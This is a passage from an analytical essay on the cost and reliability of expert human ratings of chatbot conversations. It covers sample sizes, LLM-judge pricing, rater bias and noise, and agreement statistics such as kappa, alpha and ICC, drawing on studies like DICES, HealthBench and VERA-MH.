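Assuming *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.2 on a five-point scale, *n* is about 392 conversations per chatbot, or 784 in all. If three raters spend 20 minutes each on every conversation, the comparison takes about 784 hours of rating. Because *d* is squared, halving it to 0.1 quadruples the work to about 3,140 hours.

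These figures are only as accurate as the assumed *s*. Finch and colleagues quote standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3 from Smith and colleagues' earlier study, which would put *n* between 251 and 663. They calculate that their 100 conversations per chatbot had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4 when *s* is 1, and the formula gives a similar number, 98. If a team collected QUEST's minimum of 130 replies from each chatbot, it would reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 or more.

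The table shows the cost of 784 hours of rating at published rates, on the assumption that all of these people would work at the same speed. It leaves out *F*.

| Raters | Hourly rate | Cost of 784 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology postgraduates in China | 35 yuan | 27,440 yuan (about $3,900) |
| Experienced online annotators, 2022 | $20 | $15,680 |
| Clinicians, as valued in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | $100 | $78,400 |
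| Clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | about $177 | about $139,000 |
| Oncologists, highest cited rate | $500 | $392,000 |

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a team may write 40 scenarios and run each one ten times, and conversations about the same scenario resemble one another. If scores within a scenario correlate at 0.1, the standard correction multiplies the required number of conversations by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the team would need about 745 per chatbot.

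Dependence between scores can also save money. Vowels and colleagues give every chatbot the same cases, so a hard case lowers all their scores. If two chatbots' scores on the same case correlate at 0.5, analysing the difference between them on each case halves the number of conversations needed. This only works if the cases affect both chatbots similarly, which is less certain in a long conversation, where each chatbot's replies steer the patient differently.

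Rating more conversations reduces only random variation, so it doesn't correct the bias of a strict rater. A sample large enough to compare average scores may also be far too small to catch a rare but dangerous reply.

### Paying again after each update

Expert ratings apply only to the replies the experts read. When an update changes a chatbot's replies, the team can keep its rubric and trained raters but has to buy new ratings. Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that providers frequently update their models, sometimes without clearly labelling the new version, so a developer may need to test again without having changed anything.

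Small changes to a chatbot's instructions can matter too. Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5, a small language model, and the number of answers that passed automatic checks on the use of sources fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Vowels and colleagues compared a plain instruction with one that asked the chatbot to offer warm emotional support. With reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for handling risk rose from 87.3 to 93.4 out of 100 under the supportive instruction. Nemotron 3 Super's score, at its default setting, fell from 88.8 to 82.7. A team that had rated only one version of the instructions could not have predicted either result.

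A team can compare a new version with the old one more cheaply by reusing the old ratings. Under the assumptions above, each update then needs 392 new conversations and 392 hours, so four updates a year take 1,568 hours, or about $157,000 at $100 an hour. This works only if the raters are exactly as strict as they were last time. The team can check this by mixing some old conversations into the new batch, which takes more rating time.

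### What a cheaper design gives up

Using one rater per conversation is often an efficient way to compare two averages. Suppose half the variance in a single rater's scores comes from real differences between conversations and half from the rater's random error. Averaging three raters' scores removes a third of the variance, so the team needs a third fewer conversations, but each one takes three times as long to rate. Total rating time therefore doubles for the same precision. But with one rater per conversation, the team can't measure disagreement or notice that a rater has misread a transcript. Rating a portion of the conversations three times, as the MATRI team did, keeps some of that information and takes less time than rating all of them three times.

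Badawi and colleagues had three experts write the scoring scheme and answer key, and left most of the scoring to trainees. The trainees' scores matched the experts' 78.8% of the time, counting neighbouring scores as matches on six of the 20 items. This probably uses the experts' time where it is most valuable, but most of the final scores depend on how trainees interpreted the experts' scheme.

*Move by Move* (2026) had five licensed psychologists label what therapists, human or simulated, were doing in each turn. It capped labelled therapist turns at 60 per transcript so that the budget would cover more transcripts. More transcripts give a better picture of how therapists differ, but anything that happens only late in a long session goes unlabelled. Capping the conversation itself has a similar effect. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 20-turn conversations ended before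 the chatbot had reached safety planning or a referral. They marked the missing stages "not applicable", which is fair to the chatbot but leaves its behaviour at those stages unknown.

Rating isolated replies is cheaper still. The 27 clinicians who received $65 a session rated replies one at a time, seeing only the user message before each, and together they covered 375 replies from 810 conversations. One member of the research team rated 270 whole conversations, so the evidence about how a chatbot's behaviour builds up over a conversation came from only one person.

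Finch and Choi note that interactive evaluation takes more time and effort than rating finished conversations, but gives the rater a better sense of what the system can do. Undergraduates who talked to Finch and colleagues' chatbots took a median of 8.1 minutes per conversation, nearly three times as long as it took to rate a finished one as a whole. Each interactive rater also has to hold a separate conversation, while several readers can share one transcript, though they can't ask the chatbot anything themselves.

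ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 professional tasks, but its main results cover only 245 of them because preparing expert-scored examples for the automated judge took so much labour. The sample included too few healthcare and computer science tasks to report separately, so readers interested in medical advice have only an overall score, to which medicine contributed very little.

### The price of an LLM judge

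In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 text-criterion pairs, with texts that included chatbot replies and whole dialogues (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). Their figures work out at about $0.37 per 1,000 judgements for GPT-5.6 Luna and about $4.10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev, a "decision model" that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, cost just over $0.01 per 1,000.

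Longer texts cost more to judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), 5,586 judgements of long research reports cost $130.06, or about $23 per 1,000. Commey gives rough costs per 1,000 evaluations of $10 to $50 for an LLM judge and over $1,000 for people, based on a summary of the literature rather than a measurement.

The price of a human judgement depends on its type. The clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* gave two ratings for each of about 16 replies per session, which works out to roughly $2,000 per 1,000 ratings. Finch and colleagues' annotators made about 240 quick yes-or-no marks per conversation, at about $35 per 1,000 marks. An LLM judge can therefore be hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than a clinician, but the gap is much smaller for a lay annotator making yes-or-no marks.

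These prices exclude the experts' work of writing the criteria and validating the judge. If K-Bench took 159 hours of clinicians' time at $100 an hour, that time would cost about $15,900, or 64 cents for each of its 25,000 conversations. At Rao and Callison-Burch's prices, 107 automated judgements would cost between 4 and 44 cents. So even in a very large evaluation, the clinicians might cost more than the judge. In a small evaluation of perhaps 300 conversations, having one clinician rate each conversation would take fewer ratings than the 478 that K-Bench needed to calibrate its judge.

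The price also does not account for wrong verdicts. On whole dialogues, Rao and Callison-Burch's three LLM judges matched the human label 47% to 57% of the time. A single human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 65% of the time. The human raters were not necessarily experts. The LLM judges read a rewritten version of the raters' instructions, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

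A second automated judge costs almost nothing but adds little as a check on the first. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about half expected from independent judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. Even with the best possible thresholds, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. A team that wants a second judge with different errors may still have to pay a person.

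Once experts have rated a set of transcripts, a team can test any number of new judges on it without paying the experts again. If chatbots change so much that the team needs a new set, it must pay experts the full hourly rate to rate it.

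## How rater bias arises

Rater bias is a systematic shift in a rater's scores that does not come from the quality of the conversation. Paying for more ratings doesn't correct it. Suppose a pharmacist reads a chatbot's answer about taking ibuprofen with a blood pressure tablet and gives it 3 out of 5 for accuracy. To reach that score, she read the answer, decided what "accurate" covers, weighed what the answer got right against what it left out, and turned her opinion into a number. Different biases can enter at each step.

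### Reading with expectations

A pharmacist rating a chatbot may have an opinion of it before reading its answers. If the page names the product, she may look harder for mistakes in a cheap model than in one she has heard praised.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment on such expectations. The researchers recruited 162 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had each use one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first saw a page giving a model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page was accurate. Another third, the oversold group, used a weaker model than the one on the page, such as GPT-3.5 presented as GPT-5. The final third,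 the undersold group, used a stronger model than the one on the page.

Participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. They gave the ratings below before anyone had sent the model a message.

| Group | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate description | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

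Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, but the gap did not close, even though the oversold group generally had worse models. Two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. If ratings had followed ability, the undersold group should have finished ahead.

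Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score the quality of the finished work and found that the descriptions had no clear effect on it. Stronger models led to better work (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), but the coefficient for the description was 0.14 and not significant. This is weak evidence that the descriptions had no effect, since the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human raters' average at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters correlated with one another.

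Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted how much their opinion of it changed (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence), as did how much more capable they felt after using it (0.47 and 0.36), but the quality of their work did not. The result for expectations is partly circular, because someone who reports that a model exceeded their expectations has almost reported a better opinion of it. Morabito and colleagues reply that they measured the two at different times and on different scales. The result for feeling capable is less open to this objection, because it concerns the user and not the model.

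Expectations also changed the conversations. On the initials task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases stayed closer to the model's wording. In an interactive evaluation, a rater's expectations may therefore alter the transcript as well as the score, and hiding the system's name from people who read the transcript later would not undo that. The initials task was the last and the most open-ended, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with time or with how open-ended the task is.

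Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. This is too strong for expert evaluation, because their participants were lay users giving overall impressions. Expectations are less likely to sway a pharmacist checking whether an answer names the right dose, although they can sway her more when the criterion is "helpful" or "shows good judgement".

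### Interpreting the criterion

The rater has to decide what the criterion means. Two people can read the same conversation carefully and still disagree about whether it is "safe", because they have different ideas of what could hurt someone.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023) collected enough ratings to study such differences. It used 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each of its 123 US raters, recruited across age and ethnic groups, answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. Removing 19 raters for poor-quality work left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question about problems such as harm, bias or misinformation.

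*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. At those rates, a majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call it unsafe about 78% of the time, and a majority of three White raters about 30% of the time, so the label from a panel of three could depend on whom the team hired.

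Few conversations divide raters this clearly. Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with earlier ones from the US and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either sex to rate one safe. The results on age are hard to use because the text says that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but a figure caption says that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

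Demographics explain only a small part of the differences between raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that adding demographics to models of several safety datasets reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25%, leaving about 95% of it between people with the same recorded demographics. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which concerns images, reports that women tended to give higher harm scores than men, but only with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Recruiting one rater from each group therefore adds some variety of background but misses most of the differences in opinion.

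Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call these differences diversity rather than bias. I think they are right about the lynching conversation, because if Black raters recognise a threat that others miss, "correcting" their severity would make the result worse. The argument is poor when raters assess a drug dose, because a rater's background can't make a wrong dose correct. Most safety criteria fall between these two cases, and clinicians also have principled disagreements with one another.

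Experts may interpret safety differently from crowd raters. A trust and safety specialist at Google labelled each of the same 350 conversations, and a pool of five specialists checked the labels. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" on 30%, and only the crowd did on 4%. These specialists also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have noticed real harms that the crowd missed, or they may have applied company policy more strictly.

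### Weighing the evidence

Our pharmacist now has to weigh the answer's strengths against its omissions, and she may judge its substance by its style. In *Style over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that this distorted people's judgements of how many factual errors the answers contained. A confident tone should mislead a pharmacist less easily than a lay reader when the subject is ibuprofen, but the answer may also touch on kidney disease or pregnancy, where she is less sure of herself. Users' liking for agreeable answers, which OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o, is a related problem.

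The halo effect occurs when a rater's opinion of one trait affects their scores for others. If a reply's kind tone raises the pharmacist's mark for accuracy, the accuracy mark partly repeats the mark for tone. This could matter a lot in a study like the knee replacement one, which scored 13 qualities per reply, because averaging 13 scores adds little information if most of them reflect one general impression.

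The evidence on halo effects comes mainly from other fields, such as essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, audits severity and halo in language models that score essays. A good chatbot may be both kind and accurate, so a correlation between those two scores doesn't prove a halo effect. A cleaner test would be to give raters the same medical advice in a kind version and a curt one, then compare the accuracy scores.

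### Choosing a number

Two pharmacists with the same opinion of an answer may still score it differently. One gives a 3 to any answer with an omission, while the other reserves 3 for answers that could mislead. This difference, called severity or leniency, affects everything a rater scores. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) reports an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.31 for 27 clinicians paid to rate chatbot replies. Less than a third of the variation in single ratings therefore came from differences between the exchanges they read. The rest came from severity and other inconsistencies between raters or within one rater's scores.

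Language models also vary in severity as raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had 33 models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The models differed in how readily they called a comment hateful, and those that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to have a higher threshold for doing so (a correlation of 0.52).

Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. If a rater turns every 5 into a 4 and every 1 into a 2, an excellent system and a mediocre one end up one point apart instead of two. There is little direct evidence of this in dialogue evaluation. Sachdeva and Boudol used ratings from more than 11,000 people as their human standard. Nine of the ten questions offered five options, but the scale worked better after options were merged on seven of those nine. This shows that raters can have trouble with a five-point scale, though the reason may be unclear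 options as much as caution. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports checking that raters of summaries used all five points. That check would reveal a point nobody used, but not one rater who gave a single 5 in 500 ratings.

What a rater has just seen can also affect the score. A mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one (a contrast effect), though most of the evidence for this comes from outside dialogue evaluation. Anchoring is the tendency to rely on one piece of information, such as a number seen earlier. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) tested for it in raters of chatbots, and its researchers knew of no earlier work on cognitive biases in that setting.

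Fatigue can also bias ratings. In DICES, the median time per conversation was two minutes, so a typical rater would have needed nearly 12 hours for all 350. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These checks catch raters who have stopped reading but can miss conscientious ones who become more lenient by the tenth hour. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. The inspection matters because a rater with a rare but sincere view of safety would trigger the same flag as a careless one.

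### What a score is made of

Statisticians separate these influences by treating a score as a sum:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + c_i + r_j + (rc)_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here *y* is the score that rater *j* gives conversation *i* on occasion *t*, and *μ* is the average score. The conversation effect *c* is how much better or worse than average the conversation is. The rater effect *r* is the rater's general leniency or severity. The rater-by-conversation effect *rc* is that rater's particular reaction to that conversation, and *e* is the error, which changes from one occasion to the next.

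Suppose the average score is 3.6 and the ibuprofen conversation is 0.4 better than average, so it deserves 4.0. The pharmacist generally scores 0.5 too low. She takes off another 0.7 because she once saw a patient harmed by this combination of drugs, and adds 0.2 because she is in a good mood today. Her score is 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 3.0.

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give names to these kinds of variation in professional judgement. Level noise is the variation in *r*, the differences in raters' average severity. Pattern noise is the variation in *rc*, and occasion noise is the variation in *e*. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

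$$\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{rc} + \sigma^2_e$$

If the pharmacist's deviations were typical, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, the total variance would be 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78, and the total standard deviation about 0.88. Making every rater equally severe would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.73, because most of the noise is pattern noise. A team should therefore find out which kind of noise is largest before paying for a remedy. Borgohain and Mariathas apply the same scheme to HealthBench, where level noise made up 2.4% of the variance.

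Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires the same rater to score the same conversation twice, ideally after forgetting the first score. Few teams pay for this. Homan and colleagues' simplest model of the DICES ratings includes only rater and conversation effects, and it accounts for 59% of the variance. Adding demographics raises this to 60%. Each rater's own effect already includes whatever their background contributes, so the small increase does not show that demographics hardly matter.

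More seriously, the model cannot detect a bias that all the raters share because, as with the outdated painkiller dose, such a bias does not make them disagree. If they all favour long answers, those answers get a higher *c*, as though they were better. If they are all too severe, *μ* is too low.

### How a severe rater can reverse a ranking

A rater's severity distorts a comparison between systems most when that rater scores more of one system's conversations than of the other's. Suppose system A merits 3.8 and system B merits 3.5. One rater scores every conversation 0.8 points too low and rates 75% of A's conversations and 25% of B's. An unbiased rater scores the rest. The severe rater lowers A's mean by 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and B's by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the observed means are 3.2 for A and 3.3 for B, which ranks the worse system higher.

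More generally, if the severe rater subtracts *b* points and scores a share *p* of each system's conversations, then

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} - b\,(p_A - p_B)$$

In the example, this is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1. The number of conversations doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

Under balanced assignment, each rater scores the same share of A's conversations as of B's. If each rater scores half of each system's conversations, A gets 3.4 and B gets 3.1, which recovers the true difference of 0.3. Equal workloads aren't enough, since in the original example, with 100 conversations per system, each rater scores 100 conversations and the ranking is still wrong. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) points out that workloads themselves tend to be uneven on platforms that don't limit how many items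 a person rates, and many platforms set no limit by default. A team using such a platform can't assume that the shares will balance by chance.

Balancing corrects the comparison, but both scores are still 0.4 too low. If the team requires a mean of 3.5 before release, A fails with 3.4 although it deserves 3.8. Balancing also doesn't correct the comparison when a rater's severity depends on the system. Suppose the severe rater dislikes only long answers, and only A writes them. With a balanced assignment, A gets 3.4 and B gets 3.5, so B again scores higher.

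### Remedies and their limits

Blinding, or hiding the system's identity from raters, is the obvious way to keep their expectations from biasing the ratings. Morabito and colleagues recommend either blinding raters or asking what they expect and accounting for the answers in the analysis. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it shows that a description can shift ratings but didn't compare blinded raters with informed ones. They also warn that blinding works only if raters can't recognise the model from its output, so some teams remove models' stock phrases. Raters can still see an answer's length and confident tone, so blinding doesn't remove any bias these cause.

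Putting conversations in random order protects a comparison between systems against contrast and fatigue. If raters score all of system A's conversations in the morning and all of system B's in the afternoon, their tiredness will look like a difference between the systems. Shuffling the conversations spreads the tiredness over both systems, but doesn't make the tired ratings any better. The order of the criteria can matter too. Finch and colleagues had raters of whole conversations score eight qualities in random order, so no quality always followed the same one. When raters scored individual replies, each quality was a separate task. Separate tasks should weaken the halo effect, since raters don't see a mark for kindness while choosing one for accuracy, but they require going through the conversations eight times.

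A team can also estimate each rater's severity and correct for it. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol use, does this with the odds of choosing one score over the score just below it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

In a dialogue evaluation, *θ* would be the quality of conversation *n*, *δ* the difficulty of criterion *i*, *α* the severity of rater *j*, and *τ* the difficulty of moving up to score *k*. Suppose a rater is equally likely to give a conversation a 3 or a 4. A rater one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, would give it a 4 only 27% of the time. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses a model of this kind to derive "fair average" scores for language learners' essays, which are the scores the essays would get from a rater of average severity.

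This adjustment works only if raters have scored some of the same conversations, directly or through a chain of other raters. Otherwise, a severe rater with good conversations may look the same as a lenient rater with bad ones. The overlap must also be fairly large. If two raters share 20 conversations and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error on their difference in severity is about 0.4 points, half of the 0.8 in the example. The basic model assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every system, so it wouldn't help with the rater who dislikes only A's long answers. The panel's average severity may also be wrong.

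Besides correcting scores, fitting the model can reveal a scale that isn't working. Sachdeva and Boudol's language models agreed well about whether comments were violent (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed that the estimated steps between the answer options were out of order.

Anchor examples, which are conversations with agreed scores, give raters a shared understanding of what each score means. Finch and colleagues showed annotators their mistakes, with explanations, after each training conversation. But the training also served as a selection test, so good agreement afterwards could mean that the annotators had learned from it or that the weaker ones had been screened out.

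Anchor examples deliberately use anchoring to pull raters towards the judgement of whoever chose the scores, so agreement rises whether or not that judgement is sound. If the person preparing the examples had marked the lynching conversation "safe", every rater would have learned to overlook what most of the Black raters saw.

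## How far experts agree, and why they disagree

When several experts score the same conversations, published studies report anything from almost no agreement to very good agreement. Some of this variation comes from the raters and the questions they answered, and some from how each team measured agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same score. Suppose two physicians each judge whether 100 chatbot replies are safe. Both pass 70 replies and both fail 7. The first physician alone passes another 12, and the second alone passes the remaining 11. They agree on 77 replies, so their percentage agreement is 77%.

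Two physicians who pass most replies will often agree by luck. The first passes 82% and the second 81%. If they had handed out those passes at random, both would have passed a reply 0.82 × 0.81 = 66.4% of the time and both would have failed it 0.18 × 0.19 = 3.4% of the time, a total of 69.8%. Cohen's kappa takes the amount by which the observed agreement ($p_o$) exceeds this chance agreement ($p_e$) and divides it by the largest amount possible:

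$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.77 - 0.698}{1 - 0.698} \approx 0.24$$

Kappa is so low because the physicians agreed mostly on passes. Of the 30 replies that at least one physician failed, both failed only 7. If passes and failures had been more evenly mixed, with both physicians passing 39 replies and both failing 38, the same 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.54.

The percentage of cases in which experts agree is hard to interpret by itself. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that clinicians who scored its models' replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. That could be weak or fairly good agreement, depending on how many replies the clinicians approved of.

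Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often raters disagree about the same reply, and $D_e$ is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. The two physicians disagree on 23% of the replies, and two random verdicts from their pool of 200 would differ 30.3% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.24. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. On a five-point scale, it can also treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

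For numerical scores, teams often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the conversations:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The two variances come from the score model for rater bias, in which $\sigma^2_c$ is the variance of the conversation effect and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ combines level, pattern and occasion noise. The ICC therefore depends on the conversations as well as the raters. For raters like the pharmacist in the earlier example, the noise variance was 0.78. If the conversations have a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.78 = 0.56. If the developer fixes the chatbot's worst failures and the variance between conversations drops to 0.2, the ICC falls to 0.2 / 0.98 = 0.20, even though the raters are as accurate as before. Kappa falls for a similar reason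 when nearly every reply passes.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Statistics can show how much experts disagree but not why, so Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) also interviewed the raters in their study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, varying how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models each answered 90 messages, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialties and approaches, practised together for 90 minutes. They then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

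| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
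| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every ICC for a single psychiatrist was below that threshold. The ICC across all eight qualities together was 0.269.

The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries means the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues describe this as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. A difference in severity is enough to produce a negative alpha, so the psychiatrists may not have ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, they would disagree every time, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ only half the time. Alpha would be about −1, although neither rater had ranked any reply above another.

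One of the psychiatrists, Expert C, gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A had given a 4.

The interviews show why the experts disagreed. Expert C gave a high mark only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few replies did. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had read the same rubric, but each applied a clear rule of their own.

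The experts also had different general priorities. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score (4.19). Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again, and gave an average of 3.76. Expert C considered how a reply would work in different cultures and for users whose circumstances the chatbot couldn't know, and gave an average of 3.64.

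Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. The average distance of the three scores from their mean was 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for replies that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is modest, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). Still, the psychiatrists agreed no better where a mistake could be fatal, even though clinical guidance on suicide is more prescriptive than guidance on ADHD.

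The paper concludes that the experts disagree on principle and that better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement. The evidence for this is good for boundaries, because Expert C's scores were almost perfectly regular and Expert C explained them in the interview. It is weaker for the other qualities. The psychiatrists gave their reasons after they had finished scoring, and people can often find a principle to fit a score they gave carelessly. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each one's scores were.

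The description of Expert C as consistently strict may also be wrong. Expert C gave the highest average scores of the three experts for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores as judgements that the replies were dangerous, which fits a strict rater. But they also state that 5 was the best score on every quality. If so, Expert C considered the replies very safe, and was strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm.

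### Two physicians and one reply

In a much larger check, using the 60,896 physician verdicts in HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. Nearly all cases had two physicians, and 77% of the verdicts were "met", so kappa is roughly 0.37.

They then found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the criterion being applied explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The physicians therefore differed little in general severity, unlike the three psychiatrists. Removing the verdicts of the seven outlier physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

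Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% of the variance as pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the reply. When two physicians both pass a good reply and both fail a bad one, the model counts the difference between the replies as part of the 81.8%. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the rate of disagreement, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. On that estimate, about 60% of the total variance is pattern and occasion noise, and about 20% comes from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about.

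Even 60% is a lot, and very little predicted where physicians would disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 300 pairs of medical specialties and found no pair that differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians seemed to agree no better on cases in their own specialty, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. A statistical model given features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion picked out the disputed case from a pair only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

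Ambiguous or incomplete messages made a clearer difference. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the user's message left anything uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, for example because the evidence doesn't settle which treatment is best. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the message was ambiguous or left out relevant facts.

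Medical uncertainty didn't divide the physicians, probably because they know which questions are open and can agree that a good reply should say so. But when a fact is missing, each physician has to fill it in. If a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning pregnancy, one physician may picture a pregnant user and mark a reply as unsafe, while another pictures a 50-year-old man and passes it. Expert B described the same difficulty to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

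Borgohain and Mariathas note that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of it would remain even if the gaps were filled. The effect looks larger when measured by the number of disputes. If cases with missing information had been disputed only as often as cases with no uncertainty, nearly a third of the disputes in this group would not have occurred. That assumes the missing information caused the disputes, which the data can't prove, since vague messages may be harder to judge for other reasons.

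Adding the missing facts to the user's message isn't always an option either, because some conversations test whether the chatbot notices that it needs to ask for them. The evaluation's designer can instead give the facts only to the raters, or tell them whether to judge the reply for a typical user or for the most vulnerable user who might plausibly have written the message.

### What training and wording change

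The best evidence that experts can learn to agree comes from VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, developed by the mental health company Spring Health. In its first trial, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) describe in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 15 licensed clinicians rated a small set of simulated conversations on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it took appropriate action. At least three clinicians rated each conversation. Two clinicians rating the same aspect of the same conversation disagreed 57% of the time, even though Belli and colleagues counted two of the response options, "neutral" and "missed opportunity", as the same answer. They attributed the disagreement to limited training and response options that were hard to tell apart.

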